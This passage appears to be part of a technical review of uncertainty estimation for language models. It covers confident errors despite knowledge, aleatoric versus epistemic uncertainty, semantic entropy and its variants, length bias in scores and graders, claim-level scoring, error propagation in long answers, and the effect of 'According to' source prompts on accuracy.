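A model can also be wrong about something it gets right when the prompt is different. *HACK* looks for confident errors of this kind:

1. Show the model three worked examples and ask the question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the accepted one exactly, count the model as knowing the answer.
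2. Ask the question again after a different introduction, with one worked example. If the greedy answer is now wrong, count it as an error despite knowledge.
3. Measure confidence in the wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, or by semantic entropy. If confidence is above a threshold, count the error as certain.

Some of the introductions are instructions to be accurate, and others are written like messages from a hesitant user. One describes, with deliberate typos, two students who only need to pass a test. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Under the six-answer test, about two-thirds of the TriviaQA answers counted as known, as did about a third of those in Natural Questions. After the new introductions, the models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known questions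 from Natural Questions. For example, Llama first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

Six matching answers are good but imperfect evidence that a model knows a fact. A model that answers correctly 80% of the time at this temperature will still get five samples right in a row about a third of the time. Six wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, since another prompt might have elicited the right answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that its own categories also depend on the prompts tried.

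The researchers checked their categories by steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to push its output towards the truth. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so it should work better where the model has the knowledge. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions where all six answers had been wrong. This supports the distinction between the two groups, but steering left most errors in both uncorrected, so it can't confirm that any one error was made despite knowledge.

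Between 9% and 43% of models' errors on questions they could otherwise answer correctly were confident, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of confidence, but there were few such errors overall. When prompts began with everyday introductions, Mistral erred on about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and about 18% of those errors were confident by first-token probability. Confident errors therefore occurred on roughly 1% of these questions. The same calculation gives roughly 4% for Natural Questions.

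The percentages also depend on where the researchers put the threshold. They chose the value that minimises the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it, so the result changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and there are two possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Right answers below | Wrong answers above | Total, all 1,000 answers | Total, 100 right and 100 wrong |
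|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 45 + 40 = 85 | 5 + 40 = 45 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 15% | 180 + 15 = 195 | 20 + 15 = 35 |

With all the answers, the rule gives a threshold of 0.5, and 40% of the errors count as certain. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it gives a threshold of 0.8, and 15% of the errors count as certain. *HACK* uses equal numbers, which is the stricter choice, and reports more certain errors with the natural mix of right and wrong answers.

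Even this stricter rule can set a low threshold. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same method, found a threshold of 0.5 for the base version of Mistral in one test. About 20% of the model's errors were above it, but a first-token probability of 0.55 is far from certain. The assistant version is stronger evidence, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. So models do make confident errors despite knowing the answer, but the figures of 9% to 43% depend partly on the threshold.

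Confident errors also tend to recur on the same questions when the prompt's introduction changes. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 41% on average (questions in both sets divided by questions in either), compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

These results suggest that rewording the prompt between samples would expose some errors that repeated sampling from one prompt misses, because errors overall overlapped by only 30% to 50% between introductions. Rewording would help less with high-certainty errors, which recur more often. Consistency across prompts doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes.

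Simhi and colleagues also found many correct answers below the threshold, even though the models had passed the knowledge test. A rule that withholds uncertain answers would also withhold these correct answers.

### Questions with several right answers

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's knowledge, and more training data or a search tool can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the right answers, so more knowledge cannot remove it. For example, if someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" are all right, and a model that has learned all three may spread its probability over them.

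Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both kinds mathematically. Let p\* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. Then

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + Σ p\* log(p\*/p)

where H(p\*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part, and is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one.

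When a question has only one right answer, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty is −log p(right answer). High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because no answer has a high probability, including the right one. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer. But Tomov and colleagues prove that such errors must be rare if the model's average loss is low and it often gives low-entropy answers. Entropy is therefore a reasonable measure of missing knowledge on trivia questions, at least for a model that is usually right.

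The guarantee no longer holds when several answers are right. Suppose a model gives three answers a probability of one third each, for an entropy of 1.10 nats. If all three are right and equally common, the model's distribution matches the true one and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only one is right, its epistemic uncertainty is log 3, also 1.10 nats. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those probabilities gives the same result for both.

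To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for questions from AmbigQA and *MAQA* (2024), a collection of questions with several right answers. They based the estimates on how often English Wikipedia states each fact. They found 31 mentions of heat as part of the fire triangle, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

They tested base and assistant versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Their measure resembles AUROC, but it asks how often a higher uncertainty score goes with higher epistemic uncertainty, and 0.5 is again guessing. Each range covers the six models:

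| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Disagreement among models predicts accuracy best on TriviaQA, but it is no better than guessing on the MAQA questions because two models can give different answers that are both right.

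Entropy could still help find wrong answers despite the near-random scores, because epistemic uncertainty in this sense differs from error. A model that assigns a probability of 0.98 to "fuel" and 0.01 each to "heat" and "oxygen" has a high epistemic uncertainty of 1.86 nats, even though its answer is always right. The "true" distribution is also only a count of mentions in Wikipedia, and more mentions don't make an answer more correct.

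*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests accuracy directly. Its researchers started with MAQA questions and used GPT-5, with human checking, to write three versions of each. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it. There are 539 questions of each kind. These are the AUROCs for the versions with one and several right answers:

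| Model | Semantic entropy, one answer | Semantic entropy, several | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.723 | 0.676 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.819 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.921 | 0.625 |

On questions with several right answers, semantic entropy works almost as well as usual in two of the smaller models but loses much of its value in the two strongest. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and repeat it, while a large model may have learned several and alternate between them, which can raise its entropy.

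The fall in stated confidence is harder to explain. The researchers showed the model its own answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct, so knowing other right answers shouldn't have mattered. The GPT-4.1 results are also imprecise, because the model made only 28 errors on the questions with one right answer and 44 on those with several.

### Ambiguous questions

*Why Don't You Know?* found lower uncertainty scores for unclear questions, such as "When was that building constructed?", than for wrong answers to clear questions, although having several possible answers might be expected to raise entropy. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently. Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification most often, but only 3.5% of the time, and Gemma, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 never did. The prompt asked for a short answer in one sentence and nothing else, which may have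 discouraged the models from asking.

The researchers counted every definite answer to an unclear question as wrong. Mixing these questions with clear ones lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy in all five models, but for Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 the fall was smaller than with questions that had several right answers. GPT-4.1's AUROC fell only from 0.731 to 0.715. In earlier results from *MAQA*, AUROC also fell more on questions with several right answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous ones. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which used only scores that don't need token probabilities, the scores also did worse once questions had several right answers or were unclear.

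Identifying ambiguous questions beforehand can make uncertainty measures better at predicting errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that six uncertainty measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. Giving the error predictor ambiguity labels improved its results, even when a model had supplied the labels. For some measures the gain was more than ten points on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect.

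Ambiguous questions don't fit neatly into the aleatoric and epistemic categories. The user can resolve the uncertainty by saying which building they meant, so it isn't irreducible, but it doesn't come from a gap in the model's factual knowledge either. Ou and colleagues consider the two categories too crude for language models and instead separate uncertainty by whether it comes from the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities or the decoder.

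### Does entropy miss a lack of knowledge?

Ma and colleagues argue that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty. They propose using raw logits instead of probabilities, because softmax discards the logits' overall level. For example, two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues suggest that higher logits indicate more thorough training on a subject, so their overall level could help to reveal what a model doesn't know.

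Their score, Semantic Energy, groups sampled answers by meaning in the same way as semantic entropy. It then averages the logits of the chosen tokens in each answer, adds up these averages over the group, divides by the total number of samples, and reverses the sign:

U = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of each answer in the group)

If the answers to each of two questions all agree in meaning, semantic entropy is zero for both questions. But if the average logit is 20 for the first question and 14 for the second, their energies are −20 and −14, so the second counts as more uncertain.

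The score did better than semantic entropy on both models and both datasets. The first two columns of AUROCs cover all questions, and the last covers those on which every sample agreed, where semantic entropy is always 0.50:

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
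| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

On questions with one right answer, a model that doesn't know the answer often gives several different ones, and semantic entropy detects this. That is why semantic entropy scores well above 0.5 on all questions in Ma and colleagues' own results. The claim that entropy misses lack of knowledge is therefore too broad, and holds only when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

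Semantic Energy helps only partly when a model's answers are unanimous. Its AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 are better than guessing but too low to separate right answers from wrong ones reliably. Ma and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy, which gives all unanimous answers the same score, so their results don't show that logits are better than probabilities. Token probability also varies between unanimous answers. It had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different models and a different selection of right answers.

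The theoretical case for logits is also weak. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training doesn't directly determine the logits' overall level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of side effects of how a network's weights are initialized and regularized. A model trained differently could therefore have logits that contain much less information about its knowledge.

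## Long answers: the effect of length and of earlier errors

Most of the results so far come from answers of a sentence or less. In longer answers, confidence scores partly reflect the number of tokens, and an early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from.

### How length alone changes a score

If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and a 40-token answer has 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. Sorting answers by sequence probability therefore tends to put short ones first, whether or not they are right.

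Length correction gives both answers a score of 0.95, but it doesn't remove the effect of length in real text. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how scores changed with length when Llama 3.1 8B translated sentences, summarised news articles and solved school mathematics problems. Sequence probability fell as outputs got longer, as expected. But the length-corrected scores, perplexity and mean token entropy, usually fell too, which made longer outputs look more certain. This is probably because the first few words of a sentence are the hardest to predict, as Yeh and colleagues found in biographies, and they count for less in the average when the output is longer.

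Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the prediction from the score. Suppose that mean entropy averages 1.0 for 10-token translations and 0.6 for 40-token translations. A 10-token translation with a mean entropy of 0.9 then gets a corrected score of −0.1, which is slightly more certain than usual for its length. A 40-token translation with the same mean entropy gets +0.3, which is much less certain than usual for its length.

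Length can help predict quality, so some of its effect is worth keeping. Longer solutions to the mathematics problems were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps, while translation quality hardly depended on length. For mathematics and summaries, the researchers therefore fitted a second line to the relationship between length and quality and added that effect back, which requires reference answers. The correction generally improved ranking in three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

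### Graders that depend on length too

Researchers must mark each answer right or wrong before they can compute an AUROC, and length can bias this marking too. ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer that this series makes up, precision is its share of the model's answer, and the F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

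If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. Several studies, including the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy, used a cut-off of 0.5, under which the full sentence would count as wrong.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that it matters whether the grader's mistakes are related to the confidence score. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, their formula for the measured AUROC simplifies to

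0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74, and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Both are underestimated, but their ranking does not change.

If the grader's mistakes and the score both depend on length, the ranking of scores can change. Suppose there are 100 answers, half short and half long, with 25 right answers in each half. A score that simply ranks short answers higher contains no information about truth, so its true AUROC is 0.50. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the 25 right long answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60. A score that ranks long answers higher also has a true AUROC of 0.50, but its measured AUROC falls to 0.40.

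Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect using seven graders, eight confidence scores, four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The models answered in one short sentence. Changing only the grader changed how the confidence scores ranked. The clearest sign of a problem was that answer length, used as a confidence score, was competitive with genuine scores under graders that compare words or embeddings, but ranked last when language models graded the answers.

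The researchers also had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The automatic scores that best matched the human marks came from Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to act as a judge, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree. These two also had the least length bias. ROUGE-L recall doesn't depend on the answer's length, but it matched the human marks less well, and it accepts an answer that lists several wrong candidates along with the right one.

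Model judges can also be biased. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence scores, its mistakes in the two roles may be correlated. They tested only questions with a single short answer, where judging is easiest. Their results are still a reason to distrust older comparisons between sequence probability and its length-corrected form, since the two differ only in how they treat length.

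### Scoring each claim

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that a single score for a long answer can't show which of its claims are correct. If three of an answer's 20 claims are wrong, even a perfectly graded score for the whole answer won't identify them. Researchers therefore split long answers into claims and score each one.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compare several ways to do this by sampling more answers to the same prompt. The simplest gives each claim the average probability, according to an entailment model, that a sampled answer entails it:

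score = (1/m) Σ P(sample j entails the claim)

where m is the number of samples. Suppose an answer says that a chemist was born in Leeds. Of ten other samples, three agree, one names another city and six don't mention a birthplace. If the entailment model is certain about each sample, the score is 0.3. Another version measures the absence of contradiction, and its score would be 0.9. The choice matters most for minor details, which most samples leave out whether or not they are true.

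More elaborate methods also split the samples into claims and match them with the claims in the answer, or build a network that links claims to the samples that support them. The long-answer version of semantic entropy turns each claim into a question and asks the model it repeatedly. Across several models and datasets, the simple entailment score did at least as well as these methods. Scoring claims usually worked better than scoring sentences, which can mix true and false claims. Bouchard and colleagues also found that filtering out doubtful claims with these scores made answers much more factual, though any such filter will also remove some true claims.

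### Ranking across answers and within one answer

A claim-level score can have a high AUROC and still be useless for finding the errors in a particular answer. Suppose a model makes nine true claims and one false one in an answer about an easy subject, then one true claim and nine false ones in an answer about a hard subject. Its confidence is 0.9 for every claim in the first answer and 0.5 for every claim in the second. Over all 20 claims the AUROC is 0.90, because most of the true claims are in the easy answer. Within either answer it is 0.50, because every claim has the same confidence.

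*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured both kinds of ranking in 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. To rule out grading mistakes, it used six tasks that each have exactly one correct output, which software can compute in advance. Models had to multiply matrices in two ways, predict what a program returns, deduce truth values from logical formulas, write the complement of a DNA sequence, and list all the words of one kind in a passage. The outputs contained almost 55,000 items, such as the individual numbers in a matrix.

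Within a single answer, the AUROC for individual items was between 0.45 and 0.70 for many of the models, so confidence often located errors little better than guessing would. When the researchers pooled all the answers, confidence ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, significantly better than it ranked individual items.

The best score for ranking was the sum of an item's token log-probabilities, which gives the same order as sequence probability. Its sensitivity to length may help, because numbers with more digits are harder to get right. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but lowered the AUROC. The size of that drop is unclear because the paper reports 23% in one place and a median of about 5% in another.

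None of these tasks involves recalling facts, and items are marked by position. If a model leaves out one item in a list, every later item counts as wrong, even if it is only one place too early. The model may give those items high probabilities, which would lower the AUROC. The closest evidence from factual text is Yeh and colleagues' AUROC of 0.57 for token probability in biographies, which is in the same low range but pools all the biographies.

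### Whether one error leads to another

Long answers tend to become less accurate as they go on. One explanation is that errors cause more errors, because the model continues from text that is already wrong. Another is that the model starts with the facts it has learned best and then runs out of them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations on GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google results. This method agreed with human markers on 89% of sampled claims. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words.

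Errors had little effect on later claims. A claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one directly before it was false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but claims further apart were not significantly correlated. The researchers also put a mistake, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over the rest of the biography did not fall.

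The evidence that models run out of facts was stronger. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when 400 words were divided between two parts of a person's life than when all 400 covered one part. But little else in a biography depends on an exact date of birth, so a more consequential mistake might have caused more later errors.

Amit and colleagues found a much larger effect on the DNA task. They took a model's partial answer, changed some earlier items from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and had the model write the next item again. Adding errors lowered the chance that the next item was right by an average of 23 percentage points, while correcting errors raised it by 12. The right answer for each item depends only on the original sequence, so the earlier errors didn't change what the model should have written. But a model may use its earlier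 output to keep its place in a sequence, which it doesn't need to do when writing a biography.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that errors in factual text are more likely after earlier errors, and that the relative risk grows with model size. The main experiments used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and 401 prompts on many subjects. Claude split each response into claims, marked each claim's tokens, and searched the web for evidence. A claim counted as false if Claude found no support for it. Chakrabarti did not have people check these labels.

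The table shows how often a claim was false, depending on the claim before it. It covers only responses that contain both true and false claims, which excludes subjects that a model knew perfectly or not at all:

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
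| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with each increase in model size, but from 1.7 billion parameters up, the difference in percentage points is almost constant. Over that range, the ratio grows because false claims after true ones become rarer, not because a false claim adds more risk to the next claim. False claims after other false claims also become rarer as models grow.

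The ratios also don't show that one error causes the next. For example, a response on a hard subject might have 80% false claims and an equally long response on an easier subject 20%, with no claim affecting any other. Both would be included in the table. Of the claims that follow a false claim, 68% would be false (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 32% of those that follow a true one. The ratio would be 2.1 only because the subjects differed in difficulty.

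### Entropy after a first false claim

Chakrabarti also compared each model with a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. The paper calls the stronger model an oracle, but it can be wrong too. For each candidate token x, the disagreement between the models is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p is the model's probability and q is the stronger model's. The average of δ, weighted by p, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper calls the variance of δ "risk", and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how much the disagreement differs from one candidate to another.

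Suppose a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 and "1930" a probability of 0.1, while the stronger model gives each 0.5. The average disagreement is 0.37 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.66. Both would be zero if the stronger model had also given 0.9 and 0.1. The first model's entropy is 0.33 nats in either case, so entropy alone can't show whether a stronger model would disagree.

Chakrabarti measured these quantities around the start of the first false claim in each response. All three jumped at the claim's first token and then fell back towards a stable level. The half-life is the number of tokens it took for half of the jump to disappear:

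| Model | Entropy before | Entropy at the first token | Entropy after settling | Half-life of entropy | Half-life of average disagreement | Half-life of its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.01 | 2.68 | 1.46 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

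Entropy therefore rises at the start of the first false claim, but most of that rise is gone within a few tokens. Chakrabarti found a similar pattern with Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-V3 as the stronger model. The first tokens of a true name or date can also be harder to predict than the rest, so a brief jump in entropy doesn't by itself identify an error.

Chakrabarti concludes that the disagreement persists after the model's own uncertainty has faded. It does last longer, but its half-life is only three to five tokens, or a few words. After settling, entropy was 11% to 45% above its earlier level, while the standard deviation of the disagreement was at most 9% above its earlier level. These figures only weakly support a hidden state that lasts from one claim to the next.

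To test whether the disagreement causes errors, Chakrabarti adjusted the first model's probabilities during writing wherever the stronger model strongly favoured a token that the first model underrated. The adjustments were designed to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. In six models from three families, they lowered the share of false claims in the rest of the response by 13 to 33 percentage points, a relative reduction of 35% to 74%. These are the best results from several settings, chosen afterwards, and some models had only about 20 responses. The method also needs the stronger model at every step, so Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit rather than a practical tool.

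A second intervention changed only the words between two consecutive false claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. Any change that led the model to write a different continuation would have prevented some of them, because Chakrabarti selected pairs in which the second claim was false. For Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of the second false claims, but half of the claims that follow a false one are true without any intervention.

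### Whether semantic entropy is blind to later errors

The paper says that semantic entropy "goes blind" on false claims that follow other false claims. To measure this, Chakrabarti sampled 25 responses to each prompt and used an entailment model to decide whether each response supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The claim's semantic entropy is the entropy over these three groups.

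Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. For Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many of the later false claims (10,900 compared with 2,858 across the four models), so the signal was weaker for most of the false claims in the comparison.

A detector might still work with a weaker signal. It has to separate false claims from true ones, and the comparison includes only false claims. If true claims had an average semantic entropy of 0.05 nats, false claims averaging 0.167 could still stand out, but if true claims also averaged 0.167, the detector might fail completely. An AUROC for later false claims against true claims would help settle the question. Chakrabarti leaves a direct test of detectors to future work.

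The theoretical argument for blindness is also inconclusive. Chakrabarti points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, while the variance of δ also depends on the stronger model's. One therefore can't be calculated from the other, but they can still rise and fall together, as token entropy and the disagreement did at the start of the first false claim. The rapid fall in token entropy doesn't explain the lower semantic entropy, because the 25 samples start from the prompt rather than from the first false claim.

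Part of the drop may occur because semantic entropy can be zero when the other samples don't mention a claim at all. If a model invents a school and then a prize won there, the other samples may not mention either. All 25 samples then fall into the "neither" group, and the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all 25 supported the claim. The entailment score that Bouchard and colleagues favour would be close to 0 for the invented prize, but close to 1 for a claim that all 25 samples supported. Some of the errors that semantic entropy misses might therefore be easy to detect with the same samples.

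### Accuracy still rises with size

The title *Reliability Scales Inversely* refers to how much less accurate a response becomes between its beginning and its end. Chakrabarti measures this as a relative rise in the rate of false claims, which is larger in bigger models. These are the results for Qwen3 on the same collection of prompts, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Model | Supported claims, whole response | False at the start | Relative rise by the end | False at the end |
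|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37% | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 52% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4B | 59% | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8B | 65% | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14B | 69% | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 75% | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The largest model is more accurate at the end of its responses than any other model is at the beginning, except the next three largest. Its error rate rises by a large proportion mainly because it starts low. The rise is about 19 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest. However, accuracy declines somewhat more steeply in larger models on a log-odds scale, which doesn't involve dividing by the starting rate.

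Accuracy over whole responses also rose with model size in the Llama and OLMo-3 families on all three of the paper's question sets. The only exceptions were in Qwen3, where the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-parameter model on biographies (65% of claims supported versus 67%) and on subjects taken from real chatbot conversations (37% versus 42%).

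## How a request for sources changes the claims in an answer

A user who wants to check an answer can ask for sources in the prompt. This request doesn't change what the model learned in training. It changes the text on which every token probability depends, so the answer comes from a different distribution:

p(answer | question) becomes p(answer | question, instruction)

A model answering closed-book can't look anything up, so "According to Wikipedia" is only more text for it to continue from. Adding the phrase to a prompt changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers, but it doesn't guarantee that true answers become more probable.

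### Content, form and length

An instruction such as "According to Wikipedia" can change the content of an answer by making it resemble text from the named source. Suppose a model has learned about a subject from encyclopedias and forums. Without the instruction, it writes like an encyclopedia 40% of the time and like a forum the rest of the time. It is right with probability 0.9 when it writes like an encyclopedia and 0.4 when it writes like a forum, so its overall chance of being right is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. If the instruction raises the encyclopedia's share to 90%, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

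How much a request for a source improves accuracy depends on whether the source is right and whether the model has learned what it says. A request to answer from a 1940s biology textbook should make the incorrect count of 48 human chromosomes more likely, because those textbooks gave that number.

A request for sources also adds quotation marks, publication names and reference numbers to an answer. These additions can change a confidence score even if the claim stays the same. If a ten-token claim has a mean token entropy of 0.8 and the model adds ten tokens of predictable citation format with a mean of 0.1, the mean for the whole answer falls to 0.45.

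Finally, answers with sources tend to be longer. Length affects most confidence scores, and GPT-4o's longer biographies contained a larger share of errors. An experiment therefore needs a comparison prompt that asks for a longer answer but not for sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) includes such a prompt.

Entropy and accuracy can fall together when the condition changes. Here are invented probabilities for one question:

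| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First false answer | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Second false answer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.33 |

The instruction lowers entropy, so the model looks much more confident, but its chance of being right falls from 50% to 10%. If the two columns were swapped, the instruction would raise both entropy and accuracy. Lower entropy implies higher expected accuracy only if the model is calibrated under both prompts, and a model that is well calibrated on plain questions may not be calibrated when the instruction is added.

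### "According to" prompting

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tested whether naming a source makes a model quote it. They added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ELI5, a set of Reddit questions that need long explanations. The models had 220 million to 175 billion parameters and answered without access to reference documents.

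To measure quotation, they introduced QUIP-Score, the share of an output's 25-character sequences that appear exactly in a chosen collection of text:

QUIP = sequences found in the collection / all sequences in the output

An output of 100 characters contains 76 overlapping sequences of 25 characters. If it includes a 60-character quotation from Wikipedia and nothing else matches, 36 sequences lie inside the quotation and the score is 36/76, or 47%. Changing the quotation's thirtieth character breaks 25 of the 36 matches and lowers the score to 14%. The score therefore misses paraphrases, and it doesn't measure whether a quotation answers the question. Complete Wikipedia articles averaged 99.9%, and random documents from a large training collection averaged 17%.

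Weller and colleagues also checked outputs by hand and found falsehoods in 10 of 50 with scores below 0.25 and in 3 of 50 with scores above 0.75. But models also quoted more when the people or things in a question and its answer often appeared together in the training text. Models tend to answer questions about those subjects more accurately anyway, so the difference doesn't show that quoting made the outputs more accurate.

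These are some of the results for ChatGPT, in percent. Accuracy is the share of short answers that exactly match an accepted one:

| Added instruction | Overlap with Wikipedia, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
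| Continue from "Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| Use nothing from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 76.9 |

The reversed instructions in the last two rows lowered the overlap, which is good evidence that the model responded to the meaning of the instruction and not just to the presence of an extra sentence.

The instructions had a weaker and less consistent effect on accuracy than on overlap. The instruction that raised overlap most on Natural Questions raised accuracy there by one point and lowered it on TriviaQA by about one. The Reddit instruction lowered overlap by 6.3 points and accuracy by 1.3. Asking for a direct quotation raised overlap slightly but lowered accuracy by five to eight points. Some of that loss may come from the scoring method, since an exact-match test can reject a correct answer surrounded by extra words.

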